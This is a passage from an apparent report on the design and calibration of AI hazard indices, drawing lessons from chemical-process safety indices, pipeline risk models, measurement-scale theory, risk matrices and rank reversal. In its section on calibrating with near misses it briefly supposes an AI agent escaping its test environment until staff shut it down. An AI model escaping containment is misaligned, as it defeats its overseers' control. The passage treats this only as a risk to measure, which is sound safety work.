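Kidam and colleagues measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line relationship with another set accounts for. It runs from 0, meaning no linear relationship, to 1, meaning a perfect one. For whole routes, ISI had an R² of 0.97 with the experts and Dow had 0.74. For the 23 individual steps, ISI's fell to 0.62 and Dow's to 0.01.

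Dow's result for single steps is odd, because its index grew out of accident cases and the panel included some of the field's best-known accident specialists. Kidam and colleagues suggest several reasons: Dow's index multiplies where the others add, it's designed for detailed plans and existing plants, and it gives little weight to poisoning. Two respectable ways of calibrating a hazard score can therefore give unrelated results for the same steps, though this doesn't show that either Dow or the panel was wrong about fires.

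ISI did much better on whole routes (0.97) than on the steps that make them up (0.62). Kidam and colleagues think this is because errors in the step scores partly cancel out when they're added together. A simpler possible explanation is that the route scores mostly reflect the number of steps. The six routes have 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 6 steps, and all three inherent safety indices rank them in that order, apart from ties. So does the panel when its step scores are added. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders fit the number of steps, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

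ISI adds up the scores of a route's steps, and its average score per step varied only from 19 to just under 21 across the six routes, so a route with six steps was bound to score far above a route with three. The "expert" scores that Kidam and colleagues used were also totals of the panel's step scores, so both sides of the comparison grew with the number of steps. Hassim, Grönlund and Hurme point out in *Inherent EHS Considerations in Process Development* that additive indices give larger scores to routes with more sub-processes.

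The number of steps can also be tested as an index. In the next table, the R² values for the four indices in the first two columns come from Kidam and colleagues. The other values can be calculated from the scores that they and Lawrence published. The last column uses the panel's gut-feeling rankings, the only ones in which the experts judged each route as a whole.

| Index | Single steps | Routes, panel's step scores added | Routes, panel's gut feeling |
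|---|---|---|---|
| ISI | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| i-Safe | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| PIIS | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Dow, steps added | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Number of steps | – | 0.96 | 0.56 |

Counting the steps does better than i-Safe, PIIS and Dow in the middle column, and almost as well as ISI. Every index does much worse against the gut-feeling rankings, where ISI and PIIS are only slightly better than counting. Six routes are too few to make the small differences meaningful or to support the claim that an R² of 0.97 shows an index works.

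Lawrence had noticed the problem. The number of steps had an R² of 0.95 with the trial index, higher than any of the costs that Lawrence compared with it. When Lawrence divided the panel's totals by the number of steps, their rank correlation with the trial index fell from 0.94 to 0.54. (Other ways of combining the step scores also change the order of the routes.)

More steps may mean more hazard. One panel member argued that each extra step needs more pipes, which account for a lot of leaks, and others thought that two steps might be three times as bad as one. If they're right, an index should rise with the number of steps, and its agreement with the experts isn't an accident. But this is a better argument for counting steps than for using the index, because anyone who only wanted to know which route had the most places to leak could count the steps in a minute, without looking up temperatures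 or toxicities.

The results for single steps are better evidence that ISI measures more than the number of steps, because that number can't contribute to the agreement there. The R² of 0.62 is respectable, but even this agreement is partly circular, because ISI's designers had used the views of the panel it was compared with on which features matter when they decided how many points each input could earn.

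A test on benzene supports the suspicion about the number of steps. Al-hamdani and Hassim (2013), in *Correlation Study of Safety, Health and Environmental Properties at Inherent Level*, scored three ways of making benzene, treating each as a single step. ISI and i-Safe had an R² of only 0.25 with each other, compared with 0.96 on the methyl methacrylate routes. ISI's agreement with an index of environmental toxicity fell from 0.92 to 0.07. Al-hamdani and Hassim thought this was partly because of the single steps and partly because the indices include different things. Three routes are weak evidence, and not every additive index follows the number of steps. Hassim and colleagues found that an additive index of small everyday leaks had an R² of only 0.23 with ISI on the methyl methacrylate routes.

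An AI index could easily have the same problem. If it added points for every tool a system can use, a system with twenty harmless tools could outrank one with three dangerous ones. Experts who scored each tool separately would seem to confirm the ranking, because their totals would also grow with the number of tools. It would be sensible to compare any AI index with a crude alternative, such as the number of tools or the release date, before counting its agreement with experts as a success.

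### An index that didn't notice a smaller reactor

An index can also agree with experts on a broad ranking but miss a change that an engineer would care about. Kidam and colleagues scored two reactor designs for making hydrogen peroxide. The conventional reactor holds 160 cubic metres and uses air, while the new one holds 7 cubic metres and uses pure oxygen at a higher pressure.

| Index | Old reactor | New reactor | Separator with mist | Separator redesigned |
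|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | 150 | 110 | 133 | 28 |
| ISI | 14 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| PIIS | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The new reactor was less than a twentieth of the size, but its PIIS score didn't change because the index's inventory bands are too wide to reflect the difference. Lawrence's panel had complained about the same fault. ISI fell slightly, while Dow's index fell from 150 (heavy) to 110 (intermediate).

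The last two columns are about the separator, the vessel that the reactor empties into. The new reactor sends out a fast mixture of gas and liquid, which can form an explosive mist in the separator. A team that scored only the reactor would have judged the plant safer and missed the part of the danger that the change had moved to the separator. Redesigning the separator to prevent the mist cut its Dow score from 133 to 28. ISI has no input for mist, so the scorer had to account for it under the general heading of process structure.

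Kidam and colleagues conclude that Dow's index is the best of the three for detailed design because it responds to changes in detail. That is useful, but it doesn't make the index accurate. They had no accident data for these designs, so they couldn't tell whether a 40-point fall was too large or too small.

### Letting incidents set the weights

With enough incidents, the weights in an index can be estimated from data instead of chosen by judgment. Kowalewski and Young tried this for the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics and PHMSA in *Data-Driven Risk Models Could Help Target Pipeline Safety Inspections*. For more than a decade, PHMSA had used an index called the Pipeline Inspection Prioritization Program (PIPP) to help schedule its inspections. PIPP turned 10 to 12 facts about each pipeline company into nine scores and added them up. Experts had chosen both the facts and the weights.

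Kowalewski and Young built a model that estimated the weights from data. It used several years of records, such as 2002 to 2004, to predict how many incidents each company would have in the following year. Most companies have no incidents in a given year and a few have several, so the model used negative binomial regression, a method designed for lopsided counts. One part of the model used the age, diameter and other features of the pipes, another used safety inspection results, and a third used past incidents. The final prediction was the average of the three.

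The new model's predictions differed from the actual number of incidents by an average of 1.0 per company. PIPP performed worst of all the methods tested. Reweighting its inputs statistically improved its predictions, so PIPP's experts had picked useful facts but weighted them badly.

PIPP also did worse than two very simple methods. One predicted that each company would have as many incidents as it had the year before, and the other used only the length of its pipelines. Length works, much as counting steps does, because a company with more pipe has more places for something to go wrong. It's a decent way to predict the total number of incidents, but an inspector can't use it to decide which stretch of pipe to look at.

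Kowalewski and Young still found PIPP three to four times better than choosing companies at random. PIPP was also built to rank companies, and an index can put them in roughly the right order while predicting their incident counts poorly. Kowalewski and Young's own model counted a small leak and a fatal explosion as one incident each, and it could wildly overestimate when a company's data fell outside the range it had been fitted to. It also still had to be checked against other years.

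The statistical weights are still the best calibrated in this section because they were tested on incidents that hadn't been used to set them. Lawrence's index was never tested this way, and an AI index couldn't be yet.

### Calibrating an AI index without a catastrophe

An index builder can learn very little from the absence of an AI catastrophe so far. Suppose that 40 frontier systems had each operated for a year without causing a catastrophe. Even if each system had an independent 7% chance of causing one that year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none did. The record also wouldn't help rank the systems, because it would be the same for all 40. That leaves near misses, experiments and expert opinion for calibration.

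A **near miss** is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an AI agent getting out of its test environment before staff shut it down. With enough near misses, researchers could do roughly what Kowalewski and Young did and check whether systems that score high for autonomy take more unauthorised actions. This would be a real test of part of the index, because a high-scoring system could behave well.

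Near-miss counts are hard to interpret. A system with ten times as many users will probably have more near misses, just as a company with more pipe has more leaks. Dividing by the amount of use would help with everyday failures, but a catastrophe might take only one skilled attacker. A lab that monitors its systems closely will also record more near misses than a careless one, so an index fitted to raw reports could penalise good monitoring. And because safeguards prevent some incidents, the counts reflect risk more than hazard.

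Incident data also goes out of date quickly. Kowalewski and Young found that pipeline incidents more than two years old didn't help predict new ones, and AI companies replace their frontier systems faster than that. Even a good model of near misses would leave open how often one turns into a catastrophe, and that rate matters most here.

In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system and others only the usual tools, such as a search engine, and compare how well both groups do a task. The results so far affect how far an index can rely on capability tests, because a trial can check whether a higher score on a biology test means more help to a person in a laboratory. If two systems score 60 and 80 on the test but help people equally, the index shouldn't treat the difference as extra hazard.

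Trials like this are better at testing one system than at ranking many. Suppose that 30% of novices succeed with one system and 40% with another. A trial would need about 350 people per system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. By the time it finished, one of the systems might be out of date.

Researchers also can't ask people to make a real weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Someone still has to judge how well success at those tasks predicts the ability to make a real weapon. Uplift trials are even less useful for assessing loss of control, because they measure how much a system helps a person, while the concern is what the system does on its own.

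Expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgments, is the only one of these methods that could cover the whole index, because experts can give opinions on every kind of catastrophe, including ones that have never happened. It can show whether the index reproduces informed opinion, but not whether that opinion is correct. A large disagreement between the index and the experts about one system might reveal a missing input.

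Lawrence's experience suggests a better way to test an index against expert judgement. The experts should rank whole systems before they see any scores. They also need information that the index doesn't use, or they'll miss whatever it misses. The set should include systems whose hazard can't be guessed from crude proxies such as age, like an old model with dangerous access or a new one with very little access. The organisers should decide in advance how much disagreement would count against the index, so that it has a fair chance of failing the test.

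Even a well-run panel would struggle to weight different kinds of catastrophe against each other. Near misses could show which systems misbehave more often, and uplift trials could show which give more help with biology, but neither would establish how much misbehavior should count relative to help with biology. Pipeline analysts could measure everything in incidents. An AI panel would have to choose the relative weights itself, with nothing outside the panel to check them against.

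## What comparisons an index score allows

Even if a panel agreed on the weights for an AI index, the totals could mislead, because adding scores relies on assumptions that may be false. A system that scores 8 for autonomy could be twice as autonomous as one that scores 4, or only slightly more autonomous, depending on the scoring table.

### Scales and meaningful statements

The usual way of handling this problem grew out of a debate about whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. A committee of British scientists spent seven years on the question in the 1930s and never agreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that they really disagreed about what counts as measurement. He classified scales by how much someone can change the numbers without losing the information in them.

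| Scale | What the numbers show | Permitted changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Mass |

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness gives talc 1, corundum 9 and diamond 10. Geologists could renumber diamond as 50 without losing information, because the scale only shows which mineral scratches which. Mass values can't be changed individually like this. Converting kilograms to pounds multiplies every value by the same number, which leaves zero at zero.

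In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if no permitted change of scale affects whether it is true. "This rock is twice as heavy as that one" passes this test because switching from kilograms to pounds doesn't change the ratio. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails because 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. "January was warmer than February on average" passes, even though calculating the averages involves adding temperatures. A rule against ever adding temperatures would therefore be too crude, and the test has to be applied to whole statements.

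PHMSA's warning that a pipe scoring 70 is not twice as risky as one scoring 35 applies this test. If the scores show only order, 70 and 35 could be replaced with 70 and 60. PHMSA says the same about inputs: a score of 8 for a pipe's coating doesn't make a failure twice as likely as a score of 4. An AI regulator with such scores could test a system scoring 70 before one scoring 35, but would have no reason to spend twice as much on it. The regulator also couldn't tell whether a fall from 70 to 60 was a bigger improvement than a fall from 40 to 35.

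### Adding and multiplying ordinal scores

Arithmetic on ordinal scores can also make the ranking depend on which numbers are used as labels. Two AI systems might be rated from 1 to 5 for biology and hacking. The first gets 5 and 1, a total of 6, and the second gets 3 and 4, a total of 7. If the top biology level were labeled 10 instead of 5, the first system would rank higher, 11 to 7, even though the raters' opinions were the same.

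Multiplying scores has the same problem. Engineers in the car industry and elsewhere use a risk priority number to decide which possible failures of a product to fix first. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency, and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. A failure scoring 10, 3 and 2 gets 60, and one scoring 4, 4 and 4 gets 64. If the severity table had used 3 instead of 4 for the second failure's level of severity, that failure would get 48 and rank below the first.

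The resulting scale is also uneven. The highest possible score is 1,000 and the next highest is 900. Very different failures can get the same score. A rare but deadly failure rated 10, 3 and 2 scores 60, the same as a frequent nuisance rated 2, 5 and 6.

A risk matrix is a grid that converts ratings of a hazard's likelihood and severity into one overall rating, such as "medium". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared these overall ratings with likelihood multiplied by severity and found that a typical matrix might correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same rating even when one risk is far larger, and in others the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

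Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why the second kind of error is unavoidable. On a plot of likelihood against severity, hazards with equal risk lie on a curve, but the cells have straight edges. Some hazards in a higher-rated cell will therefore fall below the curve and have less risk than some in a lower-rated cell.

Cox also found that risk matrices can do worse than chance when more severe hazards are less likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, a two-by-two matrix in which likelihood falls steadily as severity rises. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" begins at 0.5, and likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.1 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates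 it medium, though its risk (likelihood times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it low, though its risk is 0.14. In this example, every medium hazard has less risk than every low one.

AI harms probably follow this pattern. Chatbots give wrong answers every day, while the catastrophes that people worry about have never happened.

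### Which rules suit which scales

Better scales help only if the aggregation rule suits them. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives an example using Dutch figures for two pollutants in 1980 and 1985.

| | 1980 | 1985 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide, kg per hectare | 210 | 200 | Fell |
| Phosphorus, thousands of tonnes | 306 | 310 | Rose |
| Arithmetic mean | 258 | 255 | Fell |
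| Arithmetic mean, phosphorus in hundreds of tonnes | 1,635 | 1,650 | Rose |
| Geometric mean | 253.5 | 249.0 | Fell |
| Geometric mean, phosphorus in hundreds of tonnes | 801.6 | 787.4 | Fell |

With the arithmetic mean, whether pollution rose or fell depended on the unit used for phosphorus. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, avoids this. Changing the unit multiplies both years' results by the same factor, so it can't change which is larger.

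With temperatures, by contrast, changing the unit can reverse a comparison of products but not of averages, as Ebert and Welsch point out in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (2003). In their example, Berlin is at 20°C and New York at 27.5°C in mid-May, then 30°C and 18°C on June 1. The average of the two cities rises slightly in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The product falls from 550 to 540 in Celsius but rises in kelvins, which start from absolute zero.

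Ebert and Welsch's *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004) works out which rules give a meaningful order for which inputs. It takes the weights as given and looks for rules whose score changes smoothly and responds to every input. The table shows the paper's main results, which Welsch summarises, and adds some everyday examples.

| Inputs | Example | Rules that work |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio scales with separate units | Amounts of different pollutants | Geometric mean, with or without weights |
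| Ratio scales with a shared unit | Deaths from several causes | Many, including the sum and the geometric mean |
| Interval scales with a shared unit | Temperatures in several cities | Weighted sum |
| Interval scales with separate units | Marks from two unrelated exams | None |
| A mix of interval and ratio scales | Water temperature and pollutant load | None |

In the last two cases, a ranking is meaningful only if it uses one input and ignores the rest. Ordinal inputs with separate scales have the same limit, because they permit every change that interval scales do, and others. If the inputs share a single set of levels, ranking by the highest one works, since relabelling the levels can't change which system has the higher maximum. But then someone has to establish that "level 4" in biology is as bad as "level 4" in hacking.

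The geometric mean suits an AI index whose inputs have different units only if each input has a true zero, and few AI tests have one. For example, a system that gets no questions right on a biology test may still know some biology. The geometric mean also fixes how inputs trade off, so with equal weights, doubling one input always offsets halving another.

Welsch considers the geometric mean more prudent than the arithmetic mean for combining scores because it makes losses in one area harder to offset with gains elsewhere. This holds for things people want more of, such as forests and clean water, but with hazards it means that a low score in one area offsets more of a high score in another. A system scoring 10 for biology and 1 for hacking has a geometric mean of about 3.2, below a system scoring 4 on both. The arithmetic mean ranks the first system higher, at 5.5 to 4, which seems the safer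 order if one severe ability is enough for a catastrophe.

### Rescaling training compute

The choice of scale can determine which of two AI systems ranks higher, even when everyone agrees on the facts. An index might combine training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with a hazard test scored out of 10. System A used 10^27 operations and scores 2 on the test. System B used a fifth as many, 2 × 10^26, and scores 8. The index converts each input to a number from 0 to 1 and adds the two numbers, so the test contributes 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

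| Scale for compute | A's compute score | B's compute score | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum | 1.00 | 0.20 | **1.20** | 1.00 |
| Logarithm, from 10^25 to 10^27 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.20 | **1.45** |
| Logarithm, from 10^26 to 10^27 | 1.00 | 0.30 | **1.20** | 1.10 |
| Share of the maximum, after a system with 5 × 10^27 arrives | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 | **0.84** |

A ranks higher on the first scale, which counts each extra operation equally, and B ranks higher on the second, which counts each tenfold increase equally. Researchers usually plot AI performance against the logarithm of compute, which is a reason to prefer the logarithmic scale here. But those plots don't show where the scale should start, and moving the start from 10^25 to 10^26 ranks A higher again.

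In the last row, A and B change places because someone else trained a larger model. Welsch warns about scales based on the highest value seen so far because new data can change that value. A fixed reference value would prevent the problem, but the index's builder would have to choose it, and Welsch points out that this choice is always partly arbitrary.

Multiplying the raw inputs gives 2 × 10^27 for A and 1.6 × 10^27 for B, and A stays ahead whatever the unit of compute. But the ranking still depends on where the test's zero is set. If a system that guessed every answer would score 1, the test's designers might reasonably subtract 1 from every score. That would leave A with 1 and B with 7, and B would rank higher, with 1.4 × 10^27 to A's 1 × 10^27.

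Using only each system's rank on each input avoids choosing a scale, but it has a different problem. Welsch gives made-up figures for three pollutants in three periods.

| Period | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the three pollutants increased from the first period to the second, so adding up ranks shows that pollution got worse. The same happened from the second period to the third. But comparing the first period directly with the third shows an improvement, because two pollutants fell. A company that compared each new AI model with the previous one in this way could find that hazard rose with every release, but that the newest model was less hazardous than the first.

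When no rule is meaningful, Welsch suggests calculating many versions of the index, with different scales and rules, and reporting how often each ranking occurs. If every reasonable version puts the same system first, the choice of version doesn't affect which system leads. In the compute example, A and B each lead in two versions.

### Stepped scores

Many indices add another fault by dividing the range of a measurement into bands and giving each band a whole number of points. In the trial index that Lawrence tested on routes to methyl methacrylate, a reaction at −24°C scores 3 points for temperature and one at −26°C scores 10. The seven-point difference is a quarter of the total score for the step that makes hydrogen cyanide. Two degrees can't make that much difference to the danger, although there is a reason for the limit, since cold makes some steels brittle and the Dow and Mond indices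 also use −25°C. Everything from 900°C up scores 10, so the hydrogen cyanide step, which runs at 1,200°C, would have scored the same at 900°C.

A point also meant different things for different inputs. In the middle of the tables, it represented 100°C, ten percentage points of yield, or a tenfold change in the permitted workplace concentration of a toxic chemical. Lawrence had given each input its own table partly so that nobody would assume that equal scores meant equal danger, but adding the scores together in the index depends on that assumption.

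The expert panel had called some of the tables arbitrary, and one member said that adding scores for unlike hazards couldn't be justified. Lawrence, who came to agree with much of this criticism, called the second objection the "apples and pears" problem and asked, for example, whether a pressure of 10 bar and a temperature of 300°C should ever get the same score.

The same thing could easily happen with AI tests. Suppose an index gives 1 point for a test result below 25%, 2 points from 25%, 3 from 50% and 4 from 75%. A system that gets 49% on three tests earns 6 points, while one that gets 51%, 51% and 26% earns 8, although its average is more than six percentage points lower. Chance can also change a system's points. If a system answers half the questions correctly on average, its result on a 100-question test will typically vary by about five percentage points, so repeating the test could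 easily move it across the 50% line.

Lawrence replaced points with physical quantities. For example, an engineer could convert the mass of an explosive chemical into an equivalent amount of TNT and calculate the area the blast would damage. The engineer could then tell from the units which arithmetic to use, since tonnes multiplied by harm per tonne gives harm. The second index estimated possible deaths this way, so fire, explosion and poisoning were measured in the same unit.

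Welsch describes the same solution for pollution. A tonne of phosphorus over-fertilises water about as much as ten tonnes of nitrogen, so scientists can convert one into the other and add them. The choice of unit then no longer affects the ranking. Nobody has such a conversion for AI abilities. A continuous scale could still remove the jumps at band edges, but its builder would have to choose between scales, as with compute.

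### When a rough screen works

Psychologists routinely average ordinal scores, and Stevens accepted that this often gives useful results. The error depends on how unequal the scale's steps are, so it may be small when they are fairly even. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's categories to guide data analysis at all. Their objection is fair if the categories are used to forbid useful calculations. But an analyst who ignores the categories still has to explain why A should outrank B when another sensible scale reverses their order.

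Cox also proposed a minimum standard called weak consistency, which requires every hazard with the top rating to have a higher risk than every hazard with the bottom rating. Even a crude three-by-three matrix can meet this standard. Only one three-by-three design also meets two further conditions, one against sudden jumps between ratings and one for consistent colouring. In that design, the whole row for the lowest likelihood and the whole column for the lowest severity are green (the bottom rating), the cell that is highest on both is red (the top rating), and the other three are yellow.

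If each scale runs from 0 to 1 and splits into equal thirds, no green hazard has a risk above 0.33 and no red one has a risk below 0.44, so the matrix always ranks red hazards above green ones. It is much less reliable for yellow hazards. A 30% chance of the worst possible harm is green, with a risk of 0.3, while a hazard at 0.4 on both scales is yellow, with a risk of only 0.16. This is a serious weakness for AI catastrophes, because the green row includes everything from a negligible chance of disaster to a chance of nearly one in three.

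Many risk matrices fail to meet even a minimum standard of logic. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the papers it examined contained matrices in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix using real data about the risk of catching 12 infections from blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections tended to be rarer (correlation −0.81), which is the situation Cox had warned about, but the matrix still put the infections in broadly the right order. Epstein-Barr virus, a common infection, was rated medium and had a calculated risk of 90, while the infections rated low had calculated risks from 0.003 to 3. The reversals appeared only after the researchers added invented data points. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

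The matrix's agreement with the calculation offers limited reassurance, because the calculation also used an arbitrary scale. Its frequencies were estimated from data, but its severity numbers came from judgment, with each level set at ten times the one below. On that scale, Epstein-Barr virus scored 90 and HIV scored 0.1. If each level were a hundred times the one below, Epstein-Barr virus would score 900 and HIV 1,000, reversing their order.

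A rough screen can most safely rank one AI system above another when the first scores at least as high on every input and higher on at least one, a relationship called dominance. The first system's total then stays higher under any positive weights and any relabelling of the levels that keeps their order. With five inputs rated from 1 to 5, for example, a system that gets 4 or 5 on everything will always outrank one that gets 1 or 2 on everything. Totals of 15 and 12 alone don't guarantee a stable ranking, because the system with the lower total may score higher on some inputs.

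Dominance is more common when the inputs rise together, as many AI capabilities do, than when one rises as another falls. Companies often restrict access to their most capable systems, so an index that summed capability and access would include many systems rated high on one and low on the other. An extremely hazardous system can also have a low total. A system rated 5 for biology and 1 for everything else gets only 9 points out of 25, and a screen that tested only the systems with the highest totals would probably miss it.

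## How weights and aggregation rules reverse rankings

If one AI system is better at biology and another at hacking, dominance can't settle their order, and the index has to weigh one hazard against the other. The ranking is then open to rank reversal, in which two systems change order although neither has changed. This can happen when the index's builder changes the weights or the aggregation rule, or when someone adds a system to the ranking or removes one.

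### Weights as rates of exchange

Suppose testers give every AI system the same biology and hacking tasks. System A solves 10 biology tasks and 2 hacking tasks, and system B solves 6 and 5. The index multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results. A is ahead by four biology tasks and B by three hacking tasks, so A ranks higher whenever the biology weight is more than three-quarters of the hacking weight.

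The weights in a sum are rates of exchange. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) explains that the ratio of two weights shows how much one input must rise to offset a one-point fall in the other. But people usually choose and read weights as measures of importance. In one method, experts divide 100 tokens among the inputs, giving more tokens to the more important ones.

Experts' opinions about the importance of biology and hacking can't settle how much a hacking task should count relative to a biology task, because that also depends on how testers divide each field into tasks. If experts call the two fields equally important and the index gives every task the same weight, A leads B by 12 to 11. Now suppose the testers split each hacking task into two smaller ones, and each system solves both halves of the tasks it solved before. B then leads by 16 to 14, though neither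 the systems nor the experts' opinions have changed. The index depends on how many extra hacking tasks would add as much hazard as one extra biology task, so it would be better to ask the experts that, even though it's a hard question.

Fixed rates of exchange also allow compensation, where a low score on one input makes up for a high score on another. In Lawrence's trial index, a reaction at 600°C with a 95% yield and a reaction at room temperature with a 25% yield both get 8 points for temperature and yield together. Compensation makes sense for harms that add up, such as expected deaths from fire and from poisoning at the same plant. It makes less sense for an AI system that could help someone grow a pathogen, because being bad at hacking doesn't make the system less able to give that help.

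### Combining the same scores in four ways

Kidam and colleagues published Dow scores for all 23 steps of the six routes to methyl methacrylate and added them up for each route. The next table also gives each route's average and highest step scores. The last column gives the total area exposed to fire around the steps, based on the Dow guide's radius of 0.256 metres per point. Bold marks the most hazardous route in each column.

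| Route | Sum | Average per step | Highest step | Total area, hectares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene via methyl propionate | 1,257 | 419 | 432 | 10.9 |
| Isobutylene | 1,311 | 437 | 491 | 11.9 |
| Propylene | 1,367 | 342 | 390 | 9.8 |
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 1,428 | **476** | **547** | 14.2 |
| Ethylene via propionaldehyde | 1,545 | 386 | 418 | 12.3 |
| Acetone cyanohydrin | **2,355** | 393 | 527 | **19.9** |

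The cyanohydrin route is by far the worst when the scores are added, mainly because it has six steps, but it is the third safest when they are averaged. The butyl alcohol route is the worst by both the average and the highest step. The safest route is methyl propionate by the sum and propylene by the other three rules.

The sum of the step scores measures the hazard of the whole plant, which is useful if any step could fail and the harms would add up. The highest step score measures the hazard of the worst single unit. Dow designed its index to score one unit at a time, so using the highest score is closer to the intended use than adding the scores together. It also suits catastrophes better, but it ignores every other step, so a route with five steps at 547 would score the same as a route with one.

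The average is the hardest aggregation rule to defend. If the butyl alcohol route gained a fourth step that scored 200, its average would fall from 476 to 407, even though the other three steps would be just as dangerous. An AI index that averaged over a system's tools would have the same fault, because a developer could lower the score by adding a harmless tool such as a calculator.

The total area is a compromise between the sum and the highest step. Area grows with the square of the score, so high-scoring steps count for more than they do in a sum. The total area also has a physical unit, but it would count some ground twice because the circles around neighbouring steps would overlap.

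These scores also depend on whether F3 is capped at 8. Jensen and Jørgensen think the guide requires this cap, which would make 320 the highest possible Dow score. Twenty of the 23 scores are above 320, so Kidam and colleagues evidently didn't apply the cap. Applying it would lower most of the scores and might reorder the routes again. The Dow bands wouldn't separate the routes, because every step falls in the severe band.

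The aggregation rule affects some rankings more than others. In Lawrence's trial index, the butyl alcohol route is the safest by the sum and the average, and ties for safest by the highest-scoring step. The cyanohydrin route is the worst by the sum but only fourth of six by the average. *Development of an inherent system safety index (ISSI)* (Sultana and Haugen, 2022) presents a newer index that adds up how far each feature departs from a harmless state. It also ranks the butyl alcohol route as the safest. The Dow scores differ from both indices largely because of quantity. According to Kidam and colleagues, the Dow penalty for inventory is much higher for the butyl alcohol route than for the methyl propionate route, while the other indices they tested barely reflect the difference.

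An index can also use different aggregation rules at different levels. Lawrence's trial index counts only the highest-scoring chemical in each step, then adds up the steps. One member of the expert panel asked why it ignored the other chemicals, and the panel thought small amounts of several chemicals could be worse than the same total amount of one. If scores for biology, hacking and loss of control shared a common scale, an AI index could add up the scores for abilities that help with the same kind of attack, then report the highest score across the three areas.

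### Adding or removing an item

A ranking can reverse even if the index's builder keeps the stated weights and the aggregation rule the same. The most common way to put inputs on the same scale, as Paruolo and colleagues describe, is to set the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. If the builder takes those two values from the items being ranked, adding a new item can change the other items' scores, as the larger model did in the training compute example.

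In the next table, systems A and B have the same results as before. C solves no tasks, and D is a new system that is useless at biology but very good at hacking. The index is the sum of the two scaled inputs.

| System | Biology tasks | Hacking tasks | Index before D | Index after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.85 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 20 | – | 1.0 |

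Before D is added, the hacking scale runs from 0 to 5 tasks, so each hacking task adds 0.2, twice the 0.1 that a biology task adds. D extends the hacking scale to 20 tasks, so each hacking task adds only 0.05, half as much as a biology task. The stated weights are still equal, but a hacking task now counts for a quarter of what it did relative to a biology task. B stays ahead of A only while the best hacking result is below 7.5 tasks.

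Removing a system can also change the ranking, even a harmless one like C. If C's developer had withdrawn it before D arrived, the lowest results would have been B's 6 biology tasks and A's 2 hacking tasks, and A and B would have tied at 1.0 each.

Researchers have argued about this problem since the 1980s, mostly in connection with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a decision-making method developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty. Users compare options two at a time on each criterion and say how many times better one is than the other. The original version turns these judgments into shares that add up to 1, then combines the shares using weights.

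Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, gave an example in which adding a copy of one option reverses a ranking. As Zhü, Cooper and Yáng (2014) describe it in *Resolving Rank Reversal in Consistent and Independent AHP Models*, Saaty's method ranks three options in the order B, A, C. Adding D, an exact copy of B, moves A into first place, ahead of B and D. The following scores produce that reversal with three equally weighted criteria.

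| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average share before D | Average share after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| D, a copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Adding D lowers B's share of criterion 1 from 9/11 to 9/20, because D also scores high on that criterion. A's share of criterion 2 falls only from 9/11 to 9/12, because D scores low there.

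As a remedy, Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the highest score on that criterion instead of the total (reviewed in de Farias Aires and Ferreira, 2018, *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*). B would then stay ahead, because adding a copy can't change the highest score. But adding an item that scores higher than all the others can still change it. In the example with AI tasks, the lowest result on each test is 0, so dividing by the highest result gives the same scores as the table, and adding D still reverses the order of A and B.

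Saaty didn't accept that rank reversal was always a fault, and he and Vargas defended it in *The legitimacy of rank reversal* (1984). They argued that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision, according to Mazurek and Calvo's summary in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025). Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) illustrate this in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* with a woman who likes two hats almost equally but leans towards the first. When the shop assistant finds another hat identical to the first, she buys the second because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat.

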